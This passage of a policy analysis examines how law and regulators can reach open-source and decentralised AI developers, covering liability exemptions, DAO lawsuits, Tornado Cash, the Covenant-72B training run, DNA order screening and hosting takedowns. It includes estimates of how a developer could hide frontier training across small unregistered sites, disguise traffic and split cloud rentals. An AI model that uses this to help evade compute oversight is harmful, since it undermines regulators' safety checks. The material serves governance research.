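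The developer of a free model receives little of its benefit. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to its users and is expected to cause $1 billion of harm to other people. The world is better off with it, but volunteers who earned nothing and had to pay for all the harm would be foolish to publish it. This makes Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability especially strong for open models. Carelessness is still not excused, because volunteers can usually test a model and still give it away.

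Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects the assumption that generosity brings immunity from lawsuits, since courts generally no longer excuse charities that hurt people. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares free code with donated food and blood. Giving food away did not traditionally excuse a donor who poisoned somebody, but legislatures later created limited protections. For example, a 1996 American law protects people who donate food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm on purpose.

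A legislature could treat open models the same way, by protecting volunteers who test for known dangers and leaving reckless ones liable. Large companies would probably meet such a standard more easily than small groups, which have neither lawyers nor insurance. In the United States, a law that penalised publishing a model might also violate free speech rights. Courts in the 1990s treated some encryption code as protected speech, and Nobel and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether model weights deserve similar protection.

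### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that use them. A clause quoted by Interoperable Europe exempts developers who use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. Exempt developers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

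The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). A thousand of the chips in the treaty example would take about 290 days to reach that total. A group whose model exceeded the threshold would have to assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission could fine a group that ignored these duties, but it would first have to identify a person or organization to fine.

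The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including AI systems, without proof of carelessness. It covers products marketed after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Contributing code or uploading it to a public repository does not normally count as commercial, and neither does free supply by a non-profit.

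A free product can still be commercial. The European Union's explanatory notes give the example of products that a company supplies as part of a sponsorship campaign. A free product can also count as commercial if the developer asks users for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A volunteer group would probably be exempt, while a large company that published weights to attract business might not be. A network that sells tokens is harder to classify. A model like BLOOM is also harder to classify because its licence forbids certain uses, whereas the notes describe open-source software as free for anyone to use and change.

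If a company builds a volunteer group's model into a commercial product, the company, not the group, is liable for the model's defects. A business that substantially modifies somebody else's product and sells it also becomes liable as a manufacturer. Neither can avoid liability with a disclaimer in its contract with the victim. These rules make sense for a medical app, since the company that sells it can test the model and buy insurance, but they would not help when a criminal downloads the model directly.

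The directive also lets only individuals claim compensation, so the hospital could not claim for its own losses. An injured patient could claim if there was a commercial supplier to sue. Governments may set up funds for people who cannot get compensation from anyone, preferably without using public money. Such a fund would help victims, but it would not make a volunteer group more careful unless the group had to pay into it.

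National governments had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps and AI from 9 December 2026.

People harmed by exempt software can still sue under national negligence law. The Commission had proposed a second directive that would have made carelessness involving AI easier to prove in court, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to revive the rules. Easier proof would help the hospital once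 it had found the developer, but would not give a volunteer group more money to pay damages.

### When every member owes the whole debt

People who don't form a company can face more liability than a company's owners would. In most American states, people who run a business together for profit are partners, whether or not they meant to be, and each can owe all of the business's debts. This matters most for a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions and holds funds through blockchain software. Its members usually vote with tokens they can buy and sell.

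Ooki DAO ran a service for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, started it as an ordinary company. In 2021 they handed control to token holders, and Kistner told them this would make the business "future-proof" against regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO for trading illegally.

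The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat and posted it on the members' forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this but also wanted the agency to serve at least one identifiable token holder. It served Bean and Kistner. Nobody defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* shows that a court can treat a scattered group as a defendant, but the judge did not require any ordinary voter to pay the fine.

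Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency and earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and several of its investors for selling unregistered securities. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Lido could be a partnership and that three of the investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, could be partners because they had allegedly helped to govern it. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor because Samuels had not adequately alleged that it played a similar part. The ruling came early in the case and assumed that Samuels's allegations were true.

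In 2021 a hacker tricked one of the developers of bZx, as Ooki was then called, and stole about $55 million. Customers sued for negligence, and in 2023 a federal judge in San Diego agreed that the token holders could be partners. An AI network might face the same claim if weak security let a criminal steal a dangerous model.

Partnership liability could greatly increase the money at stake. In the earlier example, a dispersed group had $10 million and a 5% chance of losing in court, so the precaution saved it $4,000. If one member had a fortune of $1 billion and was liable as a partner, the precaution would save that member $400,000. That is still far less than the precaution's $1 billion cost, but the member might pay for cheaper tests or leave the group.

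Volunteers who give their work away are less likely to count as partners than members of a token network that charges for its models, because the volunteers are not running a business for profit. Partnership liability also falls mainly on people whom victims can identify, so it gives members a reason to hide their names or stop voting. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, voted against the Ooki case partly because she objected to making people liable for voting.

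Wyoming lets DAOs register as limited liability companies or non-profit associations. A registered group is easier to sue, but its members can generally lose only what they put in.

### Tornado Cash

Governments can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The American government tried several methods against Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they paid in without revealing which deposit was theirs. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched it in 2019. The next year, in a procedure involving more than 1,000 volunteers, they gave up the power to change or stop the main pools.

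In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The code-hosting site GitHub removed the project and suspended the developers' accounts. Deposits fell by about two-thirds in the first month, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. But the service's pools kept running because they are on the Ethereum blockchain, which computers all over the world maintain.

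Six users challenged the sanctions in a lawsuit funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allows the government to block foreigners' property, and the court held that the unchangeable code was not property because nobody could own it or keep others from using it. The judges acknowledged the danger of money laundering but said Congress would have to change the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

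Prosecutors had more success against the people who wrote the code. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in 2023, but only Storm stood trial. He argued that he could not control the pools. Prosecutors replied that the developers had kept running the website most customers used, profited from the service, and known that criminals were using it.

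In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges.

A ruling in another case gave prosecutors some help. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a similar service called Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to it reliable enough. Sterlingov had hidden his role for years, so the case shows that investigators can sometimes identify an anonymous operator. But unlike Storm's pools, which ran automatically, Bitcoin Fog held its customers' money.

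Developers cannot take back a published model, just as they could not take back the Tornado Cash pools. But while the Ethereum network runs the pools for everybody, a model does nothing until somebody loads it onto a computer, so officials could still pursue the person who runs it. They could also pursue developers who maintained a website or sold access, as they did with Storm. Volunteers who only published weights would be harder to convict, since most serious crimes require knowledge or intent. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

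### Books3 and the host that removed it

Copyright owners acted against an open-source collective through the people who stored its files. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser compiled Books3, the text of about 196,000 books, mostly from a pirate library. He wanted independent developers to have the kind of data large companies already used. The collective, EleutherAI, included Books3 in the Pile, a free collection of text for training language models, and a volunteer archive called The Eye hosted the files.

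In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and authors, demanded that The Eye remove Books3, and it did. The alliance only had to find its members' books in the collection and identify the host. It did not have to show who had trained a model on the books or sue every contributor to the Pile. Hosting sites could be a point of control in other cases too, though other people had already copied Books3 and kept sharing it.

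Authors later sued several companies that had used the books. One group of plaintiffs, including the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee, named EleutherAI alongside Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. The group then dropped EleutherAI, which was less able to pay than the companies.

The dispute may have encouraged EleutherAI to be more careful. In 2025 it released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Using such text reduces the risk of copyright claims, but it does not make a model safer. The removal of Books3 also did not affect GPT-J, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile and whose weights remained available.

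### Codes and peer pressure in community biology

Amateur biologists face some of the same questions. Community laboratories let members of the public experiment with DNA, usually for a small fee. Genspace opened one in Brooklyn in 2010. The next year, amateurs from Europe and North America drafted short codes of ethics that called for safe practice, openness and peaceful purposes. The laboratories train new members, restrict which organisms they may use, and can expel people who break the rules. The FBI has also built relationships with people in these laboratories, so that members know whom to call if they see something suspicious.

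Shared spaces make this supervision easier. In a 2013 survey of about 300 amateur biologists by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, 92% worked in shared spaces at least some of the time. A careless member of a community laboratory has to work in front of other people, whereas someone modifying an AI model can do it alone on a rented computer.

The iGEM competition, in which several hundred student teams engineer organisms each year, has stricter rules. Teams must describe their safety precautions and name a responsible supervisor. They can freely use organisms on an approved list but need permission for others, and they may not release modified organisms outside the laboratory. When students became interested in gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, iGEM began requiring special permission for those too. It can disqualify a team that breaks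 the rules, so students who have worked for months towards a prize have a strong reason to obey.

Nobody has shown how many accidents these measures prevented. Community laboratories have had no known disasters, which is encouraging, but most of their projects could not have caused one. They have no general duty to report accidents, and the people who join them may be more careful than those who stay away. The evidence for iGEM's methods is somewhat better, because reviewers see projects early and can make teams change them. But researchers have not compared similar iGEM teams with and without the rules.

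Peer pressure has failed to restrain people who wanted attention. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits, injected himself with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. A few months later Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotechnology company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment in front of an audience in Texas. Other amateur biologists criticised them both. California responded with a law requiring sellers of gene-editing kits to warn customers not to use them on themselves.

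Open-source AI groups have tried similar methods. BLOOM's creators wrote an ethical charter and a licence that forbids harmful uses, but somebody would have to discover a violation and go to court to enforce the licence. More than 300 researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher after he let his model post thousands of messages on the board it was trained on, but he had already published the weights by then.

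## Can a dispersed group train a frontier model out of regulators' sight?

A dispersed group may be hard to sue, but it still needs computers to train a frontier model. Frontier developers use data centres that consume as much electricity as a town, so officials can find these centres from satellite images and power records. Decentralised training spreads the work of training one model across computers that many parties own and link over the internet, so there could be no large building for officials to find.

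### Why training needs fast connections

Developers usually give each of many groups of chips a copy of the same model. Each group processes different text and computes how the weights should change to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average these changes and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Each update requires exchanging as many numbers as the model has weights, and a large training run needs hundreds of thousands of updates.

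Inside a data centre, the links between chips carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Home connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 updates. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging each update would take about eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years.

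Participants can train a model together over slow connections if they share their changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. Sharing once every 500 steps, instead of after every step, cut traffic 500-fold with little loss of quality.

Participants can also send less data by sharing only the largest changes and rounding them to a few possible values. Each participant adds what it left out to its next update, so small changes that keep going in the same direction add up and are eventually sent.

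These savings make training less efficient, because copies that train apart learn different things, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

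### How Covenant-72B worked

The training run for Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralised one so far, measured by the amount of computation used. The company Covenant AI published the model in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Participants joined through the Bittensor network and earned its cryptocurrency.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which participants trained separately for 30 steps in each round, which took about 20 minutes, and then compressed the result before sharing it. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Since participants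 also shared only once every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the machines spent 94.5% of their time computing. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh the size, had needed more than eight minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so Covenant AI needed a way to catch cheats. A program called a validator tested whether a participant's update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also compared how much the update helped with text assigned to that participant and with other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant had probably copied somebody else's work, and the validator gave a negative score.

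The finished model, Covenant-72B, answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text, got 65.6%. An earlier decentralised model, Consilience 40B, got 24.2%, about what guessing would get. Its developer, Nous Research, described that run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* mainly as proof that the method worked. Covenant-72B was a large improvement but still well behind other companies' models. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024.

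Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B needed 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is about 21 times that, and the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 starts to apply is about 210 times that. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took about 140 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Newer frontier models have probably used more.

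### Who took part?

Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in training Covenant-72B to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are powerful data-centre chips. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, from a cryptocurrency review site, puts the price of eight at $240,000 to $320,000. Renting them cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Participants could use an ordinary internet connection, but few people have that kind of hardware at home. Some accounts still made the project sound like a hobby. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain services, describes a few dozen anonymous participants on home internet connections.

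Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on registered places on the network. The true number may be higher because places can change hands, or lower because one owner could have held several. On average, only 24.4 participants were active at any time (Own Your Mind mistakenly reports this as a peak), and the validator accepted updates from at most 20 in each round. Renting 24 of these machines for the full six months would have cost about $5 million.

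Covenant AI managed the project much as any company would, and an official with questions about the model would have known where to start. The paper has nine named authors. The researchers chose the training data, changed the schedule when too few participants turned up, and adjusted a setting when progress stalled. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes Templar, the system used for the run, as one of three platforms the company was building on Bittensor. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at one American company, Cloudflare.

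On 10 April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. It accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network himself, for instance by suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company. Steeves had not answered these claims in detail when Own Your Mind reported them. Within hours of the announcement, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, sold about $10 million of Bittensor's currency, according to BlockEden.xyz. A supposedly leaderless project therefore had one founder who could withdraw from it and another who allegedly had too much power.

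Even if officials had stopped the company, the network might have continued. BlockEden.xyz reports that other participants restarted all three projects from the published code. They then announced a trillion-weight model for May 2026, about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, but they do not appear to have finished it.

### Is decentralised training catching up?

Some projects claim to be larger than Covenant-72B because their models have more weights. The company 0G claims this for DiLoCoX, a training method that it says can handle 107 billion weights, but Covenant AI trained a complete model that anyone can download. Cruz's Orion-100B has 100 billion weights, but it trained for only about two days, on 1.1 billion tokens. That training used 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 700 times fewer than Covenant-72B's. The run was meant to test whether the system worked, and its 48 chips were all in American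 data centres.

Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues described in July 2026, comes closer to volunteers training a model at home. Pluralis divided the model into seven parts, so each machine had to hold only one. Contributors used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and came and went throughout the 40-day run. The system got 63% as much training from its computing power as a data centre would have. But the model had only 8.6 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens, so training it took about a twentieth of the computing used for Covenant-72B.

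If no participant holds all the weights of a model divided this way, a court could have nobody it can order to delete them. Pluralis-8B did not pose this problem, because Pluralis decided which machines could join, used its own machines to average the updates, and saved copies of the parts in cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, though they hope later ones will be.

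Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, frontier runs still used about 1,000 times as much computing. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue for that long, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A decentralised network with that much power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. People contribute equipment to Bitcoin because they expect to be paid, and Epoch AI valued that equipment at about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware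 for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI, so a new network would have to attract that investment from scratch.

Growth has slowed since March 2026. At the earlier rate of 20-fold a year, somebody would have completed a run about nine times as large as Covenant-72B by December, but nobody appears to have done so. If growth returned to that rate from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralised run would reach the European threshold about a year later and the Californian one about nine months after that.

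### A developer that wants to hide

One party can use the same methods on computers it owns in many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) recommends calling this "distributed" training, to distinguish it from community projects with no central coordinator. Large companies already do it openly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. A developer could also do it to avoid attention.

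*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how far such a developer could get. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. He assumes the strictest rules anyone has proposed, under which governments would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and register every group of chips at least as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100s, or about two standard servers. The hidden developer keeps each site just below the registration threshold, links the sites at 100 megabits a second, and trains for up to two years.

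Rahman's model estimates how much of this work would be useful:

useful computing = operations performed × η × χ

- η (eta) is the share left after the losses from splitting the work between sites. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies that have drifted apart.
- χ (chi) is a further penalty because each site has little memory. The developer has to train a smaller model on more text than is ideal.

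If the developer buys hardware for 34 sites, with 16 Nvidia GH200 chips at each, the chips together perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. With η at 0.37, this is equivalent to 10²⁵ operations in a data centre. With χ at about 0.63, the resulting model is only as good as an ideally sized one trained with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Goal (operations after η) | Sites | Hardware cost | Useful computing after both losses |
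|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the proposed ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, as for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, the Californian threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The project with 34 sites is the most worrying, because it would cost $31 million, which many companies and rich individuals could afford. It would also overshoot the legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Union presumably counts every operation, however inefficient, so about 13 of the sites, costing around $12 million, would be enough to cross it.

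The larger projects are much less attractive. A developer that spent $3.8 billion would waste more than 90% of its computing and be left with the equivalent of the amount OpenAI used for GPT-4. The model would be better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved since then, but far behind the frontier. Anyone with that much money could get far more from an ordinary data centre, if the law allowed them to build one.

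The time limit also depends on the treaty. Developers rarely train one model for very long, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. Rahman calculates that at today's pace of improvement, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worthwhile. He allows two years only because he assumes a treaty has slowed progress for everybody. Without one, a hidden developer that trained for two years would probably finish with an outdated model. Rahman replies that six months of training would still be enough to cross the thresholds, though the model would be worse.

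His figures become less reliable as the projects get larger. He took the main efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. He also assumes the developer can find enough good text, which could mean tens of trillions of tokens. But in earlier versions of his model, he was too pessimistic about compression. He assumed participants could compress their updates 16-fold, and Covenant AI managed 146-fold with little harm to the result.

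The existing European and Californian laws would be easier to evade than the treaty Rahman has in mind, because neither makes owners register their chips. A dishonest developer could rent space in a few commercial data centres without telling the regulator, and would not need to scatter its hardware.

### How could officials find it?

Monitoring internet traffic would not help regulators much. A hidden site could send less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American household can download at 310. The traffic would be encrypted, and the developer could vary its timing to look like video streaming. Limiting connections to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but no government is likely to impose such a limit on everybody's internet access.

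Rahman thinks officials should look for the chips and the people who install them. Distributed training wastes computing power, so the developer must buy more chips than it would for one data centre. It also needs staff to set up and repair machines in many places, and any of them might report the project. He recommends rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme under which people who expose financial fraud receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. He rates such rewards as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, whose employees are harder to reach and protect.

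The smallest projects could still escape notice. The chips for the 34 sites would cost about $15 million. Hao Global, the Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, had exported or tried to export chips worth at least ten times as much. The case shows that investigators can catch such a buyer, but also that the buyer can order a lot of hardware before being caught.

Once inspectors found a site, they would have to move quickly, because a raid on one site might only warn the others. With some newer training methods, a run can continue after losing a few sites. Rahman suggests inspecting all the suspected sites at once.

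Rahman's main proposal is to make owners register any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Older chips are often slow but have plenty of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they would fall below the proposed limit on speed, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. A site with more memory can train a larger model, which avoids much of the waste.

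All 34 sites in the example would then need registering, because 16 GH200s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory. The developer could switch to chips with less memory, but the largest model that fits on one unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates the developer would need five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10²⁵ would cost about 50% more. The rule would affect few ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes.

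A 50% increase would not deter someone who could already afford $31 million. The extra sites matter more, because each one gives a neighbour, supplier or unhappy employee another chance to report the project. The register also has to include chips that people already own, or a developer could buy old ones. The location checks that Ansari describes would help with new chips, but they would not work on many already in use.

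### Renting instead of buying

A developer could avoid buying chips by renting them. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole job. Criminals do something similar when they split a large bank deposit into small ones so that the bank won't report it.

The European threshold counts all the computing used to train a model, wherever it took place, so splitting the work does not change what the law requires. Splitting does make the total harder to discover. One cloud company might see a few hundred chips exchanging data with unfamiliar addresses, which could have many explanations. Several companies that compared their records might recognise a single project, but they would need a system for sharing customer information. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates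 only every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could delay some exchanges to disguise the pattern.

Renting cloud computers still leaves more evidence than hiding machines in warehouses. Each cloud company has a payment record and can suspend the account, if it checks who its customers are. Rahman's developer avoids those checks but has to buy the hardware, find the buildings and keep the staff quiet.

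### Volunteers or a rich developer?

Nearly all the danger of secret training comes from developers with money, because a company with 34 hidden sites does not need to recruit in public. Volunteers who want strangers to join have to advertise, and Bittensor's public records show how many places were active in each round. A regulator can watch such a project from the start, although it may struggle to decide who must obey the law.

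Volunteers also have much less to spend. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six leading start-ups in decentralised AI had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025. Spent entirely on hardware, that would have covered the $91 million project in the table but not the $441 million one. A very rich backer could change this by paying participants generously. Regulators would then need to regulate the backer, whose money might be easier to trace than the volunteers.

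A dispersed group can get a capable model more cheaply by starting with weights that a company has already published. Further training needs less communication than training from scratch, because many participants can generate and score answers separately. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights. It is doubtful that this improved the model, since one set of tests found the result slightly worse than the original. But a group that succeeded with a stronger model would benefit from the original developer's computing without paying for it, and the thresholds for training from scratch might never matter.

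Volunteers can also help a secretive developer without meaning to. Covenant AI published its methods, and Rahman raised the compression in his model from 16-fold to 150-fold after seeing its results. A well-funded developer with a reason to hide could use the same methods without inviting anyone to join.

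## Can suppliers, platforms and buyers do what courts cannot?

A developer that hides its training run still has to get its chips from somebody. Other developers need a cloud company, a website to host their weights, or customers. Most of these businesses have addresses and assets, so a government can threaten them even when it cannot threaten the developer. Legal scholars call such a business a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman argued for making gatekeepers responsible where ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer. But the gatekeeper must be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer must not be able to go elsewhere.

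For AI, this means there must be few suppliers, and developers must have no easy substitute for what those suppliers sell. The government must be able to punish a supplier that ignores the rules. If the supplier is a shell company, like the chip smuggler Hao Global, officials have to regulate the firm that sold to it. Suppliers must also be able to tell dangerous customers from ordinary ones.

The number of suppliers matters because a customer can try again after a refusal. Suppose each supplier independently recognises a dangerous customer 90% of the time. The chance that all of them refuse is 73% (0.9³) with three suppliers but about 0.5% with 50, so the customer will almost certainly find one that sells. Requiring suppliers to report suspicious orders to the authorities would help, because the customer's first attempt would have a 90% chance of producing a report, however many suppliers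 were left to try.

### Screening DNA orders

Biotechnology has the closest precedent. DNA synthesis companies receive a sequence online, make the molecule and post it to the customer. Scientists used synthetic DNA to make poliovirus in 2002, and in 2006 a newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted it properly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The American government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

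Suppliers check both the customer and the order. They check whether the customer's institution exists, whether the customer works there and whether they have a good reason to want the material. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a person reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. A vaccine laboratory can still buy what it needs, but a stranger with no laboratory should be refused.

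Many suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids may not screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, and the largest companies generally do screen, so probably much more than 10% of orders are checked. But suppliers that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

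Audits have also found serious gaps at companies that do screen. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, nearly all the suppliers shipped material they should have withheld, even though the organisation receiving it had no laboratory. The suppliers that failed included most of the tested members of the industry's own screening consortium. A criminal would still have needed equipment and considerable skill to use the material.

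The United States replaced its earlier screening framework with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

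The rule leaves privately funded buyers free to use any supplier, so it would not have stopped Jia Bei Zhu, whose companies stocked the Reedley laboratory without federal research grants. It also covers only new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories can still be misused (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to test the screening software, may not get enough money to do so. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers.

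The European Union is considering a law that would bind every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary advice, set out in the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. Ministers were considering a legal requirement in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

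Rules in one large market can influence suppliers elsewhere. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers would have to follow rules covering the whole American market to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins think such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The current policy will have less effect because a foreign supplier can ignore it and still sell to private American buyers.

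Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants criminals to be unable to tell which suppliers would let an order through, so that every attempt risks a report to the police.

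DNA screening does not depend on finding an AI developer. If an open model helped somebody design a pathogen, a supplier could refuse the DNA order without knowing who had trained the model. Screening cannot help with harms that need no materials, such as damage from a computer worm.

### Cutting off criminals' hosts and banks

In 2008 the criminals behind much of the world's spam controlled their networks of hijacked computers through servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Brian Krebs, a reporter at the Washington Post, sent evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. They cut it off on 11 November, and spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. Google reported that spam had returned to its earlier level by late March 2009.

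The operation therefore worked for about four and a half months. McColo depended on very few companies, which cared about their reputations and could easily tell which customer to disconnect. But the spammers could find another host. McColo also got back online for several hours a few days after the shutdown, long enough for one group to move its controls to servers in Russia.

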